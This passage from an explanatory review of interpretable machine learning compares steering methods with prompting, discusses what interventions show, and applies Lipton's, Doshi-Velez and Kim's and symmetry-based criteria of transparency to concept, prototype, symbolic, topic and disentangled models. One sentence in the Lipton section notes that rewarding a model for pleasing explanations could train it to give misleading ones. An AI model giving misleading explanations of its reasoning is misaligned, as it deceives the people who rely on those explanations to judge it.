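So prompting no longer always scores highest. The method of Heyman and Vandeputte also beat it on the smaller Gemma model, by 0.871 to 0.731, though its answers were less relevant to the instructions. The vectors of Bao and colleagues beat prompting on the smaller Gemma model (0.803 to 0.698) and on Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 to 1.060), where they tested 100 concepts. But prompting still beat every steering method on two of four models when the instructions were about the answer's format, such as how many sections to write.

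The low ranking of sparse autoencoders holds up better, though the gap is smaller than it first appeared. When Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled posts to name the features, sparse autoencoders scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, on several of their question-and-answer sites, but prompting still did better. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on the different ones in the original comparison, perhaps because names like "baseball" are easier to follow than machine-written descriptions.

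AxBench scores also don't measure damage to a model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues measured accuracy on school mathematics problems while using steering vectors or prompts to push models towards unrelated concepts. Vectors added at every token reduced accuracy by 68 to 90 percentage points, vectors added at a few prompt tokens by 18 to 29 points, and prompting by 4 to 18. However, steering vectors were harder to override than prompts when the user told the model to avoid the concept. Prompting is therefore still the sensible first choice for ordinary use. All these tests used fairly small models from 2024, so the ranking could differ for current ones.

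### What an intervention can establish

People use interventions to support three claims:

- Dependence: the output depends on the unit.
- Meaning: the unit represents what its name says.
- Causation: changing the named thing in the world would change the outcome there.

Evidence for dependence is often taken as evidence for the other two. The small bird model can show why this is a mistake. Imagine that every red-winged bird in its training photographs sat among reeds, and that the "red wing" unit learned to detect reeds. With "yellow beak" held at 0.6, the model gives these results:

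| Photograph | "Red wing" unit | Probability of red-winged blackbird |
|---|---|---|
| Red wing, reeds | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Red wing, lawn | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| Black wing, reeds | 0.9 | 0.67 |
| Black wing, lawn | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Changing the unit from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the probability from 0.29 to 0.67, so the output depends on the unit. The unit's name is still wrong, as comparing the photographs shows. Even if the detector were perfect, this test wouldn't show that the concept determines the bird's species, since dyeing a crow's wings red might change the model's answer without changing the species.

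Improved accuracy after a correction doesn't necessarily establish a unit's meaning either. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a system that classifies pictures from captions. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the system most often got wrong. But the added concept was the top-ranked one for the correct class, so it hinted at the answer. The result shows that the classifier uses the caption, but not that the concept was visible in the picture.

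*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes a better control. The experiment raises the units for the concepts labelled as present in a picture, then raises the same number of units with the links between names and units shuffled. The benefit depended on the correct links, which is evidence that the names carry some meaning. This result doesn't rule out leakage, since a unit that mixes "red wing" with "reeds" would still do better than one chosen at random.

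Steering provides somewhat different evidence, because people can read the resulting text. Successful steering confirms what a direction does when someone adds it at a well-chosen strength. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that it confirms the feature's label, but a direction that makes a model write about baseball isn't necessarily active whenever the model reads about baseball. The label therefore needs a separate test on ordinary text, which their method includes because it picks features by the posts that activate them.

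Causal language makes it easy to confuse a change in the model with a change in the world. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a model that predicts what an agent will see. Setting the model's "moka pot" concept to zero made the pots fade from the predicted picture. This is good evidence that the prediction depends on the concept, and some evidence that the concept's name fits, but the intervention had no effect on the real pots.

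For example, Knab and colleagues ask what a model would predict if a room were less bright. Lowering the "brightness" score shows how the final layer responds to that change. Dimming the lights in the room might also change the scores for "bed" and "indoor", and so lead to a different prediction.

The same issue arises when correcting one concept also updates the model's other concepts. If a birdwatcher reports a red wing, lowering the probability of a yellow beak from 0.6 to 0.2 makes sense, because the report is evidence about what kind of bird this is. But if someone has dyed the wing red, the beak's colour hasn't changed, so its probability should stay at 0.6. The model receives the same correction in both cases, so the person making it has to know which case applies.

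Koh and colleagues say that they change the model's value for a concept, not the concept in reality. Swelling, for example, can help predict arthritis without causing it. A doctor can correct the model's arthritis grade knowing only that the grade depends on the value for swelling and that this value represents swelling, but deciding whether to treat the swelling requires evidence from patients, such as a clinical trial.

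## Judging whether a representation is transparent

Interventions show whether an output depends on a unit, but people deciding whether to use a system usually want to know, more broadly, whether they can understand how it works. Developers often call their models "transparent" or "interpretable", but these words have several meanings, and a model can fit only some of them.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

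Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates three things that people mean by a transparent model:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm, for example because they can prove that it reaches a unique solution.

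A deep encoder meets none of these criteria, whatever kind of unit it feeds, so they are only useful for comparing what happens after the encoder.

Simulatability depends mostly on size. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier has 112 attributes and 200 species, so its final layer has 22,400 weights. A person who needs five seconds per multiplication could check one species' score in about nine minutes, but would need 31 hours to check that no other species scores higher. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable in themselves. A very large one may be less transparent than a small neural network.

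A model's size also doesn't always indicate how much work one prediction takes. A balanced decision tree with about a million leaves is far too big to read, but it reaches each answer after 20 yes/no questions. Symbolic systems are often similar, because a conclusion may use only a few of their many rules. In ProtoPNet, adding up a species' ten main similarity scores is easy, but computing the scores means comparing 2,000 prototypes with 49 positions in the photograph. Topic models are harder to simulate, because although calculating a word's probability from known topic shares takes one short sum, inferring the shares takes many rounds of updates. Nobody could work through a variational autoencoder's decoder by hand.

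Decomposability depends on what a model's units mean. A concept bottleneck model meets this criterion if its concept values match their names. A prototype's picture only partly explains its unit because it doesn't show which property matters. Symbols have clear roles in the rules but may be linked to the input incorrectly. Disentangled factors have no explanation until someone names them. Topics are usually read by their most probable words, which Lipton counts as a post-hoc explanation.

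The weights may be unclear even when every unit has a clear meaning. Lipton points out that a linear model may associate vaccination with either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Similarly, the weight on "red wing" could change sign when a developer adds "black body" to the list of concepts. A weight describes a concept's contribution given the other concepts in the model, so it is not a fact about the concept alone.

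Systems whose final layer is trained separately do better on algorithmic transparency, since training a linear layer on fixed concept values is a well-understood problem. Joint training loses this advantage because the encoder changes at the same time. Hand-written rules need no learning algorithm, although the network that supplies their facts does. Disentangling methods do badly because the random seed can affect the result more than the choice of method.

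Lipton notes that people meet none of the three criteria, because nobody can trace how a brain reaches a decision. Doctors can still explain a diagnosis afterwards by pointing to similar cases, but such explanations can mislead. Admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that reflected an applicant's race or sex, and a developer who rewards a model for pleasing explanations could likewise train it to give misleading ones.

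Transparency doesn't make a model right. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the model to allocate treatment, patients with asthma would have received less. A doctor could notice this problem from a readable weight on "asthma", but not from a high accuracy score.

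### Three levels of evidence

Lipton's criteria concern the model's form. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, instead ask how a developer could show that an explanation helps someone. They distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.
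- Human-grounded: people, often without special training, do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and the developer calculates a substitute measure, such as the number of units in an explanation.

For the middle level, they suggest asking people to choose the better of two explanations, to predict the model's output from an explanation and an input (forward simulation), or to say what would have to change for the model to give a different output (counterfactual simulation). Forward simulation tests understanding more directly than a choice between explanations, because people may prefer an explanation they learn nothing from.

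Doshi-Velez and Kim classify the word-intrusion test for topic models as a form of forward simulation, because people have to tell the model's true output from a corrupted version. This seems to overrate the test, since someone who spots the odd word in a list has recognised a theme but hasn't predicted which topics the model will find in a new document.

Substitute measures take little effort, and most research on all five approaches relies on them. Researchers use concept accuracy and leakage scores for bottlenecks, coverage and stability for prototype networks, counts of reasoning shortcuts for neuro-symbolic systems, coherence for topic models, and scores based on known factors for disentangled representations. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate after validation, for example in experiments with people. They also accept substitute measures when a method is immature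 or when experiments on people would be unethical. Validation has to continue because measures can stop working for new models, as happened when topic coherence scores that once agreed with human judgements no longer did so reliably.

Comparing approaches is also difficult because their units contain different amounts of information. Doshi-Velez and Kim call the basic units of an explanation "cognitive chunks" and ask how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few prototypes. An explanation with five concepts and one with five prototypes both have five chunks, but a picture of a wing contains far more information than the words "red wing". A person may need longer to interpret the picture and may still focus on the wrong part. Counting units therefore works within one approach, but finding out which approach is easier to understand requires experiments with people.

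The right test also depends on the user's situation. A doctor at a bedside needs a quick reason for one decision, while a scientist may spend hours looking for general patterns. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have no serious consequences or because long experience has shown that the system works.

### Fidelity, diversity and grounding

Some researchers turn their criteria into training objectives. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, start from an ordinary linear model and make it more flexible. Their model computes

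f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

where hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its weight. Unlike in an ordinary linear model, a neural network chooses the weights for each input. If a photograph has concept values of 0.9 and 0.2 and weights of 2 and −1.5, its score is 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5. Another photograph may have entirely different weights.

Without a further restriction, this model would be no more readable than any deep network, because the weights could change abruptly between similar inputs. Training therefore penalises

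‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

where ∇ₓf(x) lists how the output responds to small changes in the input, and J(x) lists how each concept responds to them. When the penalty is near zero, the output changes about as much as the displayed weights imply, so the model behaves like a linear one around each input.

Since nobody labels the concepts, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask three things of them and pursue each in a different way:

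| Criterion | What it requires | How the network pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The concepts keep the relevant information | A decoder has to reconstruct the input from them |
| Diversity | A few non-overlapping concepts describe each input | A penalty keeps most concepts inactive |
| Grounding | People can understand each concept immediately | The explanation shows the training examples that activate it most |

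In a network trained on handwritten digits, for instance, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes and another stylised 2s. People had to infer both descriptions from a grid of examples, so the concepts are grounded in the same way as prototype explanations and share their ambiguity.

The other two methods are also indirect. Reconstruction gives more weight to whatever changes many pixels, which may not be what matters for the output. Marconato and colleagues say the relationship between sparse activations and interpretability is unclear.

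The criteria are useful for all five approaches. A concept bottleneck fails on fidelity if its list of concepts leaves out something relevant, and a topic model can fail because it discards word order, which some tasks need. Disentanglement mainly aims for diversity, while prototype networks and topic models often produce near-duplicates. Grounding is easiest to check for concepts that people have labelled and hardest for symbols learned from rules alone.

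*Q-SENN* (2023) reports that the original self-explaining network lacked accuracy and did not extend to datasets more complex than handwritten digits. It presents a version that recognises each class from a small number of features, five in its bird example, and measures all three criteria. It also distinguishes grounded features from class detectors. A feature that is active only for cardinals may separate cardinals perfectly, but "cardinal, because the cardinal feature is active" does not explain the prediction. A high purity score can therefore be a warning sign that a discovered concept is only a class detector. *Q-SENN* acknowledges that matching its features to human concepts still takes laborious manual work.

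### Translating and predicting

These lists of criteria overlap, and none specifies when a model has met them. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero and colleagues propose one testable definition, called inference equivariance. A model is interpretable to a user if two procedures always give the same answer:

- Predict, then translate: run the model and put its output into the user's terms.
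- Translate, then predict: put the input into the user's terms and let the user work out the answer.

Write m for the model, h for the user's way of reasoning and τ for the translation. The condition is

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Suppose a model receives two numbers describing a printed 0 or 1. The translation maps the first number to "is a one", the second to "is red", and the output to "is even". For a black zero, the model receives (0, 0) and returns 1, which translates to "even". The user instead translates (0, 0) to "not a one, not red", concludes that the digit is a zero, and also answers "even". The model is fully interpretable to this user if the two answers agree for every possible digit, and partly interpretable if they agree only for some.

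Under this definition, post-hoc explanations need extra care. If a simpler model imitates the original, its outputs have to match the original's, and the user has to be able to predict the simpler model's outputs. If each condition holds for 90% of inputs, the user is only guaranteed to predict the original correctly for 80%, because the two sets of failures may not overlap.

Barbiero and colleagues call a model semantically transparent when the test holds for its concepts, and functionally transparent when the test also holds for its form and parameters. If a model is functionally transparent, a person could predict what would happen if the weight on "red wing" doubled. This is difficult with self-explaining networks because they compute new weights for each input. One remedy is to store a fixed set of parameter settings in memory and have the model select one for each input. People can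 then inspect all the settings in advance, though they may not know which one the model will select.

On its own, the definition is very permissive, because in principle any function is interpretable with a suitable translation and a sufficiently capable user. Checking every input is also impossible for almost any real model. Even a user who predicts the outputs correctly may misunderstand how the model produces them. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* therefore keeps inference equivariance as a necessary condition and adds three others.

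### What the additional conditions exclude

The four conditions are "symmetries" in the mathematical sense, meaning that something stays the same under a transformation. In inference equivariance, the answer stays the same when the user changes the order of translating and predicting.

Information invariance requires a smaller representation Z that keeps everything in the input X that is relevant to the output Y. In terms of mutual information,

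I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X)

although Z contains much less information overall. A user can then ignore the pixels and check only how the output depends on Z. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* excludes traditional feature-attribution methods, such as saliency maps, because they explain an output in terms of the original inputs and don't guarantee that such a representation exists. Feature selection can satisfy the condition, but so can an ordinary deep network. This condition therefore makes a model easier to check without making its units readable.

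Concept-closure invariance requires the model's terms to mean the same as the user's, where a concept is defined as a matching set of sentences and objects. It excludes decision trees and additive models when their inputs are single pixels. A rule such as "if pixel 4,017 is bright, go left" is simple, but its terms don't correspond to anything a person would name. Prototypes, topics and disentangled factors may also fail this condition, because training doesn't tie them to the user's words. The paper treats concept bottleneck models as meeting the condition by design, although their design determines only their vocabulary, not what their detectors respond to.

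This condition is necessary because a user can misunderstand a system's symbols and still correctly predict everything it does, as with the driving system that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

Structural invariance requires the model to have a form that the user can reason with. If the user thinks in weighted sums, the model must be a weighted sum. The condition excludes concept-based models that use a deep network to map concepts to the output. It also excludes unconstrained networks for medical risk scores, because doctors expect the predicted risk to rise whenever a risk factor gets worse.

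The list of excluded methods also includes sparse autoencoders, on the grounds that the mapping from their features to the output is arbitrary. This fairly describes features inside a language model, where many more layers follow. It is less accurate when a developer names the features and trains a linear classifier on them, because the mapping to the output is then simple. A judgment of transparency should therefore cover the whole system, not just the sparse autoencoder.

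### A student and a researcher

*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* illustrates the last condition with a model that detects whether exactly one of two things is true, known as XOR. For x₁ and x₂ equal to 0 or 1, it computes

P = σ(α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β)

where σ turns a score into a probability. With α = 6 and β = −3, the score is 3 when exactly one input is 1, and −3 otherwise.

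A student can reason only with scores of the form w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. A researcher can also use a term that starts to count once both inputs are present:

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃ max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + b

The researcher can match the model exactly by choosing a₁ = a₂ = 6, a₃ = −12 and b = −3. The student can match at most three of the four cases, for example with w₁ = w₂ = 6 and b = −3:

| x₁ | x₂ | Model | Researcher | Student |
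|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) |
| 1 | 0 | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| 0 | 1 | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) | 3 (95%) |
| 1 | 1 | −3 (5%) | −3 (5%) | 9 (99.99%) |

Other weights wouldn't help, because in any score of the student's form, the values for (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to the same total as the values for (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the model, these totals are −6 and 6. The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

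A developer could make it interpretable to the student by adding a concept, "exactly one is true", with the value x₃. The score is then linear, 6x₃ − 3. But this moves the difficult step into the part of the model that detects the new concept, so a simple final layer may only mean that the complexity is elsewhere.

The example also shows that whether a model passes depends on what is assumed about the user. A real student could predict the model perfectly by reading the four rows of the table, without knowing any formula for it, but the student in the example is assumed to be unable to do this. Such assumptions have to be checked against actual people.

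### Objections to the definition

The textbook author Kevin Murphy argues that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because the right properties depend on the user and the task. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* replies that three of its four conditions already refer to a particular user, so what they require can vary from user to user while their mathematical form stays the same.

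This answers part of the objection by showing that a general definition can allow for different users, but it doesn't show that these four conditions cover everything people want from a transparent model. The paper hypothesizes that they are sufficient and calls on others to derive existing criteria from them. It also says that researchers could add or refine conditions if new requirements turn up, which makes the framework flexible but hard to refute. In the earlier paper, Barbiero and colleagues say explicitly that their definition is not universal.

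A more practical objection is that the conditions assume a known user. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* takes the user's possible mental models as given and doesn't explain how to identify them. A hospital system may serve surgeons, nurses and patients, who reason differently and may understand the same word differently. The best available answer is probably to run Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation with people from each group. If nurses can predict the system's outputs for new cases, the developer has evidence that it is interpretable to nurses, without having to describe their reasoning mathematically. If they can't, the formal conditions can help explain why. The cause may be missing information, mismatched terms or an unfamiliar form.

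Barbiero and colleagues prove that checking concepts takes fewer steps than checking raw inputs, provided that there are fewer concepts than inputs, the concepts keep the relevant information and the translation is sound. A full table for K yes/no concepts has 2ᴷ rows, one for each combination of values. Five concepts need 32 rows, but the 112 bird attributes need about 5 × 10³³. That is over 4,000 times as many as 10-by-10 black-and-white images need, and the paper uses those images as its example of an impossible check.

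Dividing a function into smaller parts helps a user understand it much more than concepts alone do. A function of 20 yes/no concepts has a table of 1,048,576 rows. If a tree of 19 two-input functions can compute the same answer, the user needs only 19 × 4 = 76 rows, although each intermediate result also needs a clear meaning. Knowing the function's form also helps. In a linear layer, for example, 112 weights and an offset completely determine a species' score.

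None of this makes the detectors easier to check. The theorem assumes that the translation is sound, which is often the main thing in doubt for a neural network.

Some researchers may also find the category theory in the 2026 paper hard to follow. The paper responds convincingly that simple examples can convey each condition. A developer can use all four conditions as a checklist without the diagrams.

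### What people learn from different explanations

Formal criteria can't show whether people benefit from an explanation. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* by comparing explanations with a simple alternative, a grid of pictures arranged by the model's predictions.

Sixt and colleagues generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy. The animals differ in the position of one pair of legs, which point inwards for Peeky and outwards for Stretchy. In a narrow middle range, the legs don't reveal which animal it is, but the colour gives a clue. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the legs, while the background is irrelevant. Because they could change each attribute separately, they could measure how much the classifier relied on it. Changing the legs reversed 41.7% of its predictions, compared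 with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background, whose effects had no consistent direction.

The main study had 240 participants. Each saw one of three kinds of explanation and then judged which attributes were relevant to the model:

- The grid showed 50 pictures in five columns, from those the model was very certain were Peeky to those it was very certain were Stretchy.
- Counterfactuals showed how a picture would have to change for the model's score to rise or fall.
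- The concept-based explanation showed patterns that an algorithm had discovered in the network, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

The grid worked better than the concepts. Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall and helped people judge some attributes more accurately. The grid left room for improvement, since participants in an earlier 50-person test had struggled to find both the colour and the shape biases with it.

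This is good evidence against assuming that higher-level units automatically help people, but it is weaker evidence about named concepts. The discovered patterns had no names, and their correlations with the model's score were only 0.21 to 0.34. With a bottleneck model that had a unit called "colour", participants would at least have known which attribute to consider. The study also used one classifier and artificial animals, so it doesn't establish that a grid would be the best explanation for a radiologist.

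Earlier studies of discovered concepts mostly asked people to assign pictures to a concept. Sixt and colleagues object that this tests whether people can recognise a pattern, but not whether they have learned anything about the model. Asking people whether they trust a model is also a poor test, because participants in pilot studies judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

Few studies test whether explanations improve people's decisions. Knab and colleagues found few user studies among the more than 100 works in their 2026 review of concept bottlenecks, and those mostly tested whether concept names made sense to people. Researchers often say that a model helps users find errors, but many of them simulate the users. In several studies of prototypes, people rated examples and matches, but these ratings don't show that the explanations improve decisions.

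A useful study would compare named concepts, prototypes and a plain grid of inputs and outputs on the same model by asking the intended users to predict the model's mistakes. Until such studies exist, claims that one kind of unit is the most understandable rest mainly on the model's form.

### The five approaches compared

The table applies the criteria to typical systems, leaving aside the encoder. "Depends" marks a verdict that varies with the implementation.

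| Criterion | Concepts | Prototypes | Symbols | Topics | Disentangled factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the calculation | Depends: easy with few concepts and a simple final layer | Depends: easy if few prototypes matter and the similarity scores are given | Depends on the number and length of the rules | No: inferring the shares takes many updates | No: the decoder is a deep network |
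| Every part has a meaning | Depends on labels and leakage | Partly: the example is visible, but the relevant property is not | Depends on the link between symbols and inputs | Depends: some word lists have no clear theme | Only after someone names the factors |
| People understand the learning algorithm | Depends: yes for a linear final layer trained separately | Only for the final layer | Yes for hand-written rules, which need no learning | Partly: the assumptions are explicit, but the starting point can affect the result | No: results vary with the random seed |
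| The units keep the relevant information (fidelity, information invariance) | Depends on whether the list is complete | Depends: accuracy is often close to an ordinary network's | Depends on whether the symbols cover the task | Depends: no if word order matters | Depends: a strong penalty discards detail |
| The units don't overlap (diversity) | Depends on the list | Depends: duplicates are common | Depends on who writes the rules | Depends: near-duplicates are common | This is the aim, but unlabelled data can't guarantee it |
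| The units match the user's terms (grounding, concept closure) | Depends: labels help, but don't guarantee it | No guarantee | Depends: rules alone may allow shortcuts | No guarantee | No guarantee without labels or other supervision |
| The user can reason with the model's form (structural invariance) | Depends: no with a deep final layer | Yes, if the user can reason with weighted sums | Yes, if the user can follow the logic | Yes for mixtures of themes | Depends on the model that uses the factors |
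| The user can predict the output (inference equivariance) | Depends on the user and the final layer | Depends on whether the user judges similarity as the network does | Depends: yes if the user knows the facts and can apply the rules | Only relevant if another model uses the shares | Only relevant if another model uses the factors |
| Usual level of evaluation | Functional, with few user studies | Functional, with some human ratings | Functional | Functional and human-grounded | Functional |
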